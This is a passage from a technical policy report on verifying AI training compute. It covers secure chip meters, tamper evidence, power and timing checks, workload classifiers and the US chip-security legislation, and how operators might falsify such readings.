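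- suitable taps, whether new or adapted from existing equipment
- small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, on which to analyse the data

The volume of data would be a serious problem. If all 25,000 chips in the example run sent 75 GB/s for tensor parallelism, the taps would receive nearly 2 petabytes per second, too much to store in full, so they would have to keep samples or short fingerprints. Traffic between replicas would be more manageable at about 13 terabytes per second, but would still total 130 exabytes over the run. Taps placed only between servers would receive less data but would not capture data sent over NVLink.

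Encryption can protect the data from outsiders, but a tap without the keys could then record only addresses and volumes. These would still help map the cluster, but they would reveal much less about what it was doing.

### Inference across many chips

Linked chips may be running a model rather than training one. The trillion-parameter model in the example takes up 2 terabytes in bf16, so holding its weights requires 25 H100s, which have to exchange activations for every token they generate. Large models can also run across several machines outside data centres. NVIDIA (2026) described in October how to run frontier-class models on eight of its small DGX Spark computers. A rule that treated every group of linked chips as a training cluster would therefore cover a lot of ordinary inference for customers, and a tight limit on pod size would slow that inference.

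Inference and training differ more in how the groups of chips connect to each other. Copies of a model can serve different customers without exchanging any data, but during training they must combine their updates. A company might serve customers from 25,000 chips in hundreds of separate groups, while ordinary training on the same chips would connect all the groups. A verifier could look for regular exchanges of similar size between groups as a sign of training, and a pod limit of several hundred chips would not affect most inference.

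Low-communication training makes it harder to tell training from inference by the data sent between chips, because its groups of chips may exchange data only every 20 minutes. Reinforcement learning also makes this harder, because most of its chips generate text, as they would when serving customers. The two uses differ mainly in where the chips send their answers and how often they receive new weights.

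## Protecting each meter against falsification

An operation count converted from a meter reading is only as reliable as that reading. An operator who owns the chips has physical access to the hardware, controls the software around it and may benefit from a lower figure. How far a verifier can trust a meter depends on what it measures, where it is located and who built it.

### Why existing counters fall short

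Programmers find slow code by setting a chip's performance counters to zero, running part of a program and reading the result. With today's counters, the operator of the example run could reset every chip halfway through and report 5×10^25 operations without altering any hardware. A secure meter must restrict resets, and O'Gara and colleagues would allow them only under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a licence.

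The count also has to reach the verifier unaltered. NVIDIA's monitoring software runs on the operator's computers, so the operator could change a number that the chip had recorded correctly. Having the chip sign its reports solves only part of this problem, because if someone alters the count before it reaches the signing component, the verifier receives a false number with a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want designers to protect the connections between a meter's components as well as the components themselves.

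### The parts of a secure meter

A secure meter needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the chip loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow and wears out too quickly to record every operation as it happens. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in faster memory and copying it to flash about once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy to make a last copy when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could add a fixed amount to the count each time it starts, to cover whatever it had not saved.

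To be safe, that amount would have to cover an hour at the peak rate, which is 3.6×10^18 bf16 operations on an H100. If each chip in the example run restarted 103 times, the number of interruptions Reflection reported for its Beam model, the additions would total 3.7×10^20 operations per chip, or 9% of what the chip performed. The counter must also be large enough not to overflow. At 40% utilisation, a 64-bit counter of single operations would return to zero after 13 hours.

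Cryptographic keys and records of used licences need protected memory, which only the meter's own components can read or change. One option is a row of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie, whose 2024 design licenses chips by clock cycles, estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits available. If each licence used one bit and covered 10^15 cycles, 100 bits would last an H100 less than two years, so regulators would have to issue licences for more cycles.

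Licences that expire also require a real-time clock, which keeps the date even while the chip is off. The operator controls the temperature and power supply, which can both affect a clock's speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could delete its licensing keys if the sensors that calibrate the clock gave abnormal readings.

To sign reports, each chip needs a private key that its owner cannot read. The verifier can then confirm which chip sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way. Having the chip generate the key itself is safest, because anyone who made the key elsewhere might have kept a copy. Each report should also include a new random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot resend an old, lower reading.

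Finally, the verifier has to know that the chip is running the right firmware. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. But older firmware without a meter also has a valid signature, so the chip needs rollback protection too. This means the chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and won't run anything older. Petrie points out that an operator can keep using a flawed release on any chip whose minimum hasn't been raised above that version. The verifier therefore needs a signed report of both the current version and the stored minimum.

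Baker and colleagues also suggest a counter that goes up by one in every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware. If it still reads zero at the next inspection, the approved firmware was present whenever the chip was running.

The H100 already has some of these parts. According to NVIDIA's product brief, which Petrie quotes, it has secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. However, NVIDIA designed these features for cloud customers who share hardware. A RAND report that Ansari quotes says they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

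### Adapting the counters already on the chip

Ansari compares three designs for a meter on or next to the chip. The cheapest design uses new firmware to add a licence limit to the existing counters, but it is also the weakest against a hostile operator.

### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose a separate "guarantee processor" that collects readings from the accelerator, checks them against the agreed rules and signs the result. The detailed data need not leave the machine. The processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its designers could publish the full design and auditors could check randomly chosen samples against it. If neither side would rely on a single manufacturer, three processors from different companies could do the same calculation and take a majority vote.

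A secure enclosure would surround the processor and the accelerator. Its walls could contain a fine conductive mesh, and sensors could detect a cut in the mesh by the change in its electrical resistance. In another version, the chip derives its secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, even if the power is off.

Enclosures like this already protect small cryptographic processors, but an accelerator is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure needs openings for air or liquid cooling that don't also let tools in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but the operator couldn't open it to replace a failed chip and would need to install spares in advance.

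False alarms would also matter in a large cluster. If each chip had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, the 25,000 chips in the example run would produce about seven false alarms a day. That might be tolerable if each alarm only led to an inspection, but not if it permanently disabled the chip.

The guarantee processor can rely on data from other machines only if nobody can alter that data in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting and authenticating all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, and that doing the same for its memory traffic would take 11%. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption and authentication, but Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor affects performance.

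### Thousands of small security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the protection over the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences, probably through the chip's owner.
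2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its own allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block authorises. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

These allowances count each block's own activity, not the chip's total arithmetic operations. Petrie's earlier firmware design counted clock cycles instead. A block that controls an adder counts additions, and one that routes data presumably counts the pieces of data it directs. Every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so none is a running total. The design can stop an unlicensed chip, but to cap a training run, a regulator would need a conversion factor for each type of block. Petrie mentions a distributed log of the chip's activity only as future work.

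The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough once each block has defences against information leaks and electrical interference. Even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip. The design effort may be a bigger drawback than the space, because the blocks complicate the chip's layout and a fault in one could stop a licensed chip from working.

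An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The main version also stores no secret on the chip, since checking a signature requires only a public key. Petrie would mix in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not unlock the whole chip. The disadvantage, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them.

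### On-chip and off-chip measurement

All of these designs require some trust in the accelerator or in hardware built closely around it. Baker and colleagues distinguish an on-chip layer of verification, which uses security features inside the accelerator, from off-chip layers, which use separate devices such as power sensors and network taps.

On-chip features give the most direct view of a chip's work, but the verifier may not trust the company that designed or made the chip. These features also have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware but usually can't repair the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

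An off-chip device is easier to replace than an on-chip one, and the verifier can have it made by suppliers it trusts. It can also be simple and slow, so its designers don't have to sacrifice security for speed. However, the operator has reason to distrust it, because a sensor inside a data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides use the same published design, take apart a random sample of the devices and limit how much data the devices can send out.

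Off-chip devices also have to infer what the chip did from outside, so their estimates are less precise. Keeping error margins small might require a device for every chip, or 25,000 for the example run. Using one for each eight-chip server would reduce that to 3,125 but increase uncertainty. In either case, inspectors would have to check that no power supply or data cable bypassed the devices.

### How well each quantity can be protected

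The table applies these considerations to each quantity. The signals to guard are those that an operator could alter to lower the reading.

| Quantity | Signals to guard | Independent reading | Measurable off the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | The record of which chips were on | Cloud bills, power records | Yes |
| Clock cycles | A clock and a counter | Other clocks on the same chip | Not yet |
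| Energy | A sensor on each supply line | Meters on the server or building | Yes |
| Operations | Counters for every block and number format | None directly | No |
| Memory traffic | Counters on every path to memory | None directly | No |
| Traffic within a server | A counter on each link | The chip at the other end | Only with redesigned hardware |
| Traffic between servers | A counter on each network port | The other server and the switches | Yes |

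**Time and cycles.** A verifier can measure time with its own clock, so the hard part is establishing which chips existed and when they were on. Cloud bills can show this only for rented chips. O'Gara and colleagues report the argument that cycle counts are less exposed to tampering, and the fact that counting cycles takes little circuitry supports it. But checking the count against the chip's other clocks is weak protection, because the operator has physical access to all of them. An antenna might eventually be able to measure the clock speed from outside the chip.

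**Energy.** Petrie and Aarne describe power readings as hard to falsify without physical changes. The verifier can also avoid relying on the chip's sensor by installing a meter further up the power supply. The bound on undeclared computation assumed a trusted meter of this kind. The main practical weakness of such a meter is that it can cover thousands of chips, so falsifying it could hide a lot of computation, though one meter is also much easier to guard than thousands.

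**Operations.** An H100 would need 528 counters to count bf16, fp8, int8 and fp32 operations separately in each of its 132 blocks. Having that many gives some protection, because disabling the counters in one block would hide less than 1% of the work. But the chip has to add the counts together, and someone who could alter the total would not need to touch the individual counters. A verifier outside the chip can only estimate operations, for example from power, or re-run part of the job.

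**Memory traffic.** The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a verifier has no cable to tap. Petrie and Aarne note that memory manufacturers are trying to add small processors to their chips, and that these could run the guarantee logic. A count kept there would at least come from a chip made by a different company than the main processor.

Every message sent over the interconnect has a sender and a receiver, so an operator who falsified the record at one end would have to falsify the other to match. Between servers, a verifier could tap the cables or replace the network card. Amazon already replaces the card with its own version, for other reasons. Baker and colleagues expect that covering all traffic within a server would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which is packaged with the accelerator.

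The quantities closest to the number of operations are not the easiest to secure. An operation count needs almost no conversion to give training compute, but the verifier has to trust the chip. Traffic between servers is easy to measure from outside, but the operator can cut it by a factor of thousands. Energy is the best compromise when the verifier distrusts the chip, because it can be measured from outside and still tracks the number of operations, though loosely.

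### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to interfere with it. A tamper-evident device doesn't prevent interference, but an inspector can detect it quickly and cheaply. Which standard to aim for depends largely on the attacker, and Ansari distinguishes three:

- Commercial companies would mostly try to exploit weaknesses in software and firmware. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could, in principle, stop them.
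- Well-funded groups that aren't states could attack some chips physically. The defences have to make this more expensive than complying.
- States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips. They could hardly do this to thousands, so the greater danger is a hidden change during design or manufacture that affects every chip.

Ansari argues that making meters tamper-evident is enough, even against states. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals, cameras and inspections to detect diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

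The number of chips in a large training run supports this argument. To hide 10^25 of the example run's 10^26 operations, the operator would have to make 2,500 of the 25,000 chips report nothing, or alter more chips by a smaller amount. If a share f of the chips shows signs of tampering and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they miss all of them is:

chance of missing = (1 − f)^n

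If a tenth of the chips were altered, inspecting 30 would leave a 4% chance of missing every altered one. If only 1% were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a similar result, but the operator could hide only about 10^24 operations. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise tampering on the chips they examine and the operator can't swap chips before the inspection.

Randomly inspecting seals would not detect a change made at the factory. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests auditing the chip's design and taking some finished chips apart to check that they match it. A change to the whole production run would be present in every sample, but inspectors would still have to find it among 80 billion transistors.

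The main objection to relying on tamper evidence is that it is useful only if someone inspects the chips and can act on the result. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for checking past use. A guarantee about future use requires more, because a government that no longer cared about discovery could break the seals and keep computing. For that case, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the meter. Smuggled chips pose a similar problem, since no inspector will see them.

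No available technology seems to be tamper-proof against states. Petrie and Aarne know of four commercial devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A licensing scheme can be useful without perfect protection if breaking each chip takes enough time and money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same case for firmware controls on exported chips, arguing that these controls would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

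### Readiness and cost

Ansari classifies coarse power monitoring and physical inspection as ready for use, but not on-chip metering. The guarantee processor's designers estimate that it may need several years to reach a high standard of physical security.

Adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators could take one to four years, according to Petrie and Aarne. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so work that began at the end of 2026 would take effect between 2030 and 2034. This estimate assumes that the largest runs keep outgrowing old hardware. If developers can train frontier models with 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, 25,000 unmetered H100s will be enough for such a run until they wear out. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, according to a study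 that Baker and colleagues cite.

Devices that operators can add to existing chips would therefore be valuable, even if less secure. The proof-of-concept guarantee processor has an upper limit of $5,000, so adding one to every accelerator would raise the price of a $30,000 H100 by up to 17%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the device and 20% if it has high-level support. Mass production would probably lower the price, but a finished version would need stronger security than the prototype.

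### Chip-security legislation

The chip security rules that the US Congress is considering are mainly meant to prevent smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The quoted provisions concern a chip's location and do not address how much it computes.

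The bill could still help metering, depending on how the government applied it. One option is for the chip to answer signals from a server, which can use the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues explain that such a system needs a private key that the chip's owner cannot copy, and a secure meter needs one too. But the bill would also accept inspections or statements from companies, which would add no security features to the chip.

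Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill's inspections would be "periodic" instead of random, which would give operators time to move evidence. Periodic inspections would also undermine tamper-evident meters, because the sampling calculation is valid only if the operator can't predict which chips inspectors will examine.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that NVIDIA had put nothing in writing. In mid-November,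 the bill was one of three chip security bills being considered for the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

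## Reading several quantities together

A second reading can expose an error in the first, because a change that affects one quantity may not affect another. For example, better software lowers the chip-hours of a training run but not its operations, and tampering with an operation counter doesn't change the reading on the electricity meter. Several readings can also help identify the work a chip did, and a timed test can show whether a chip has the free capacity its operator claims.

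### Whether cycles, joules and operations agree

A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per cycle, and every operation uses some energy, so a run's readings for operations, clock cycles and energy must be consistent with each other. This is easiest to check for the example run of 10^26 operations if it uses A100s, because Kimpson and colleagues measured energy per operation on those chips.

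At its peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second and a clock speed of 1.41 GHz, an A100 performs about 221,000 fp16 operations per cycle. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 1.1×10^21 cycles, or 8.0×10^11 chip-seconds. Suppose the chips work at their peak rate for 40% of that time and sit idle for the rest:

- computing: 10^26 operations × 1.10 to 2.19 pJ ≈ 31 to 61 GWh
- idling: 4.8×10^11 chip-seconds × 62.9 to 96.2 watts ≈ 8 to 13 GWh
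- total: 39 to 74 GWh

The highest plausible energy total is nearly twice the lowest, even though the verifier knows the cycles, the operations and the number format. If the work could have been in int8, the lower end falls to about 33 GWh. The cycle count rules out a run entirely in fp32, because the chips could have performed only 1.6×10^25 fp32 operations in the same time.

The check still limits how far an operator could understate the operation count. Ordinary fp16 work takes about 2 pJ per operation, so the run would use 64 to 68 GWh. The lowest operation count consistent with this energy and the true cycle count is between 8.1×10^25 and 9.0×10^25. The operator could therefore hide 10–19% of the operations, but could hide any number if nobody checked the counter.

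However, the same range would make some honestly reported runs look suspicious. At the 2.5 pJ per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for a layer of a trained language model, the example run would use 85 to 92 GWh, well above the upper limit. The verifier would have to widen the range or calibrate it on a sample of the real job.

A mismatch also doesn't show which reading is wrong, or whether anyone tampered with it:

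| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Too many operations for the cycles | The chip used a faster number format than declared | Someone slowed the cycle counter |
| Too much energy for the operations | The job moved a lot of data to and from memory | Someone lowered the operation count |
| Too little energy for the operations | The chip used numbers with fewer bits | Some of the current bypassed the power sensor |

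Consistency checks cannot catch an operator who leaves out whole chips. If the operator reported only half the chips, the cycles, joules and operations would all halve and still agree. The verifier would need a reading that covers every chip, such as the building's electricity meter.

Petrie's suggested clock comparison is a consistency check inside each chip. The chip could also read redundant meters, in case an attacker tampers with the wires that carry one meter's signal. Petrie argues that this works only if a mismatch triggers a destructive action, such as cancelling the rest of the chip's current licence.

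Under Petrie's sample licence, an honest H100 owner would lose an average of about three days of use to a false alarm, as they would to a power failure. If each of the 25,000 chips in the original example compared its clocks once a second, a rate of one false alarm per billion comparisons would produce about 250 over the 117-day run.

### Telling training from other work

A verifier that knows what kind of work a chip did can choose a better conversion factor. A petabyte of memory traffic corresponds to 1.8×10^17 operations in a training job at 180 operations per byte, but 3.4×10^16 in text generation at 34 operations per byte.

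Ratios between readings, such as operations per byte, help identify the kind of work the hardware is doing. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that suggests using the ratio of multiply-adds to total instructions to distinguish AI from other computing.

An average over a whole run can still mislead, because different workloads can produce the same figure. The earlier example, in which half of the operations were reinforcement learning with long answers, averaged about 62 operations per byte. Multiplying a 4,096-row weight matrix by the activations for 64 tokens at a time gives the same ratio. Readings taken every second, or separately for each chip, could distinguish the two because, in reinforcement learning, generating answers and learning from them have very different ratios of operations to bytes.

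The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for recognising AI training comes from classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled data as 3,430 jobs using ten neural-network models, with readings such as chip utilisation, memory use and temperature. But *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) describes the task as telling the neural networks apart, which is different from separating training from inference.

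The setting was also cooperative. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari, addresses the more relevant question of whether a chip is training a model. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine GPU models. Once a second, they collected nine standard readings, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, without measurably slowing the runs.

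The classifier first uses average power and utilisation to find jobs in the range typical of training. It then checks patterns over time, such as how regularly the readings repeat. It reached 98.2% accuracy and misclassified about 3% of other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the type of disguise was new to the classifier.

These results assume that the operator can't forge the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second to avoid relying on the operator's software.

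From five-second recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step and power dips briefly. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28–69%. All the recordings came from a single chip.

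A meter on the whole data centre is easier to install but gives a less detailed signal. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange data, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that needs only two power readings a second to follow this rhythm, even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run.

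That test used simulated power data, so it is weaker evidence than measurements on real chips. The detector responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other computing with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

### Testing for spare capacity

The verifier can also test a chip actively by giving it a task and timing the answer. If the operator says that the chip is free but it is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, published in February 2026 by Monfared and colleagues, tested four such probes:

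| Probe | What the chip has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash (digital fingerprint) falls below a target | Slower when a language model shares the chip, but times vary widely even without one |
| Delay function | Perform a long chain of calculations in a fixed order | More predictable times, sensitive to use of the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices on the tensor cores | Slower when a language model shares the chip, especially a large one |
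| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored in its memory | More than 350 milliseconds slower if the data have moved to the host computer |

The matrix puzzle is the closest to AI training, and the verifier can check its answer with little computation. To check that two matrices A and B multiply to give C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes three matrix-vector multiplications. Monfared and colleagues repeated the check five times. For their matrices with 32,768 rows, the five checks together take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the original multiplication. If the entries of r are random zeros and ones, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks.

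For the memory test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends fresh random numbers that the chip has to combine with the stored data. When the chip was also running a language model with 72 billion parameters, the model and the data didn't both fit in memory, so part of the data moved to the host computer and the answer came late.

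The first three probes run continuously. In ten-minute trials alongside a language model, they increased power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the model. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupied most of the chip's memory. If the test took up 60 GB of every H100's 80 GB, each copy of the example run's model would need at least 800 chips instead of 200.

The memory test is therefore more practical for chips that are supposed to be idle, and power readings are also most informative for those chips. The four probes measure the capacity available at the time of the test, so they don't give a total for past operations.

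Kimpson and colleagues object that such probes run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. The puzzles partly meet this objection, because an operator can forge a counter reading without real computing or fast access to the data, but needs one or the other to return a correct answer on time. The answer still doesn't prove which chip produced it. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which can identify the chip model but not the individual chip. They leave the thresholds for a late answer and the rates of false alarms and missed cases to future work.

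### Confirming that the declared work ran

Meters can show that a chip was active, but not that it ran the declared job. The bound on undeclared computation assumed that it did, so the verifier needs to check this separately.

One option is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the training data and settings used between them. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on its own chips and compares the results with the saved copies. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 700,000 H100-hours, or about a month on 1,000 chips. The verifier would also need access to the model and data, or a secure facility where neither side could copy them.

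Proof-of-training protocols aim to provide similar evidence from records or cryptographic proofs that the developer produces during training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these protocols depend on the operator's cooperation. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for verifying treaties.

Related methods also have limits. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that a "hollow" model can pass a cryptographic proof of inference with little computation. Proof of useful work shows that the operator performed at least a certain amount of declared computation, but the verifier still needs meters to put an upper limit on undeclared work.

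### Combining the readings in one index

A regulator might want to reduce several readings to one number, as compute markets already do. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes a unit for compute futures, announced in May 2026, that equals one H100 running in fp16 for an hour. This is effectively a chip-hour, which suits trade because buyers pay for access to the chip, but it doesn't measure training compute.

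The same paper proposes a more elaborate unit, the D-PIN SCU (standardised compute unit). It combines five measures of a server's hardware in a weighted score, with the H100 as the current reference chip, and corrects the score for the links between chips, overheating, faults and competing jobs. The unit is meant to estimate how much capacity a server can deliver, so that buyers can compare machines.

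Even capacity was hard to score consistently. For AMD's MI300X, the paper's published value and the value calculated from the datasheet differed by 74%. The researchers conclude that a score needs calibration against real performance.

Calibration would not make a weighted score suitable for verification, because a high reading can offset a low one. Suppose a verifier divides the cycles, energy and operations by their declared values and takes the average:

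| | Cycles | Energy | Operations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings match the declaration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Operation counter reads too low | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the second case, the chip appears to use 2.5 times the declared energy per operation, which would be a strong reason to investigate, but the average looks normal. Weighting the quantities differently would only change which combinations cancel out.

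A verifier can avoid this by converting each reading into a range of possible operation counts and checking whether the ranges overlap. If the readings disagree, the ranges will not overlap, even when the average matches the declaration. Where the ranges do overlap, the shared part gives a better estimate than any single reading.

### The cost of more meters

Every additional meter needs protection against tampering. Every comparison needs a plausible range for each chip model, number format and type of work, and six quantities make 15 pairs to compare. Some more detailed readings also slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute to classify inference jobs and adds 1,200–5,300% to their running time.

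More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the 15 comparisons wrongly flagged 1% of honest jobs, and the errors were independent, 14% of honest jobs would fail at least one comparison. The verifier could require two failures before investigating, but it would then miss dishonest jobs that fail only one comparison.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training and a classifier has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report for their whole collection. It would flag about 99 of the 100, but also about 300 of the other 9,900. A power meter on a whole data centre with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would raise about three false alarms a day.

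Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm triggers a report to a regulator. They suggest that cloud companies first ask customers what they are running and follow up on doubtful cases. Combining many recordings before raising an alarm would also help.

Detailed readings can also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies that recovered the design or weights of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A probe that records ten million values a second might collect far more than a verifier needs. The classifier lost little accuracy when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one value in 256, so a deployed probe could record less.

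Rahman and Tajdari's one-second readings contain no model weights, training data or code, and they describe the readings as privacy-preserving for that reason. But the MIT Supercloud experiments identified neural-network models from the same kinds of data, and a developer might not want a rival or a foreign inspector to know which model it is running.

A guarantee processor could keep the readings private and release only the result. But when it raised an alarm, the operator would have to either leave the alarm unexplained or show the inspectors the detailed readings.
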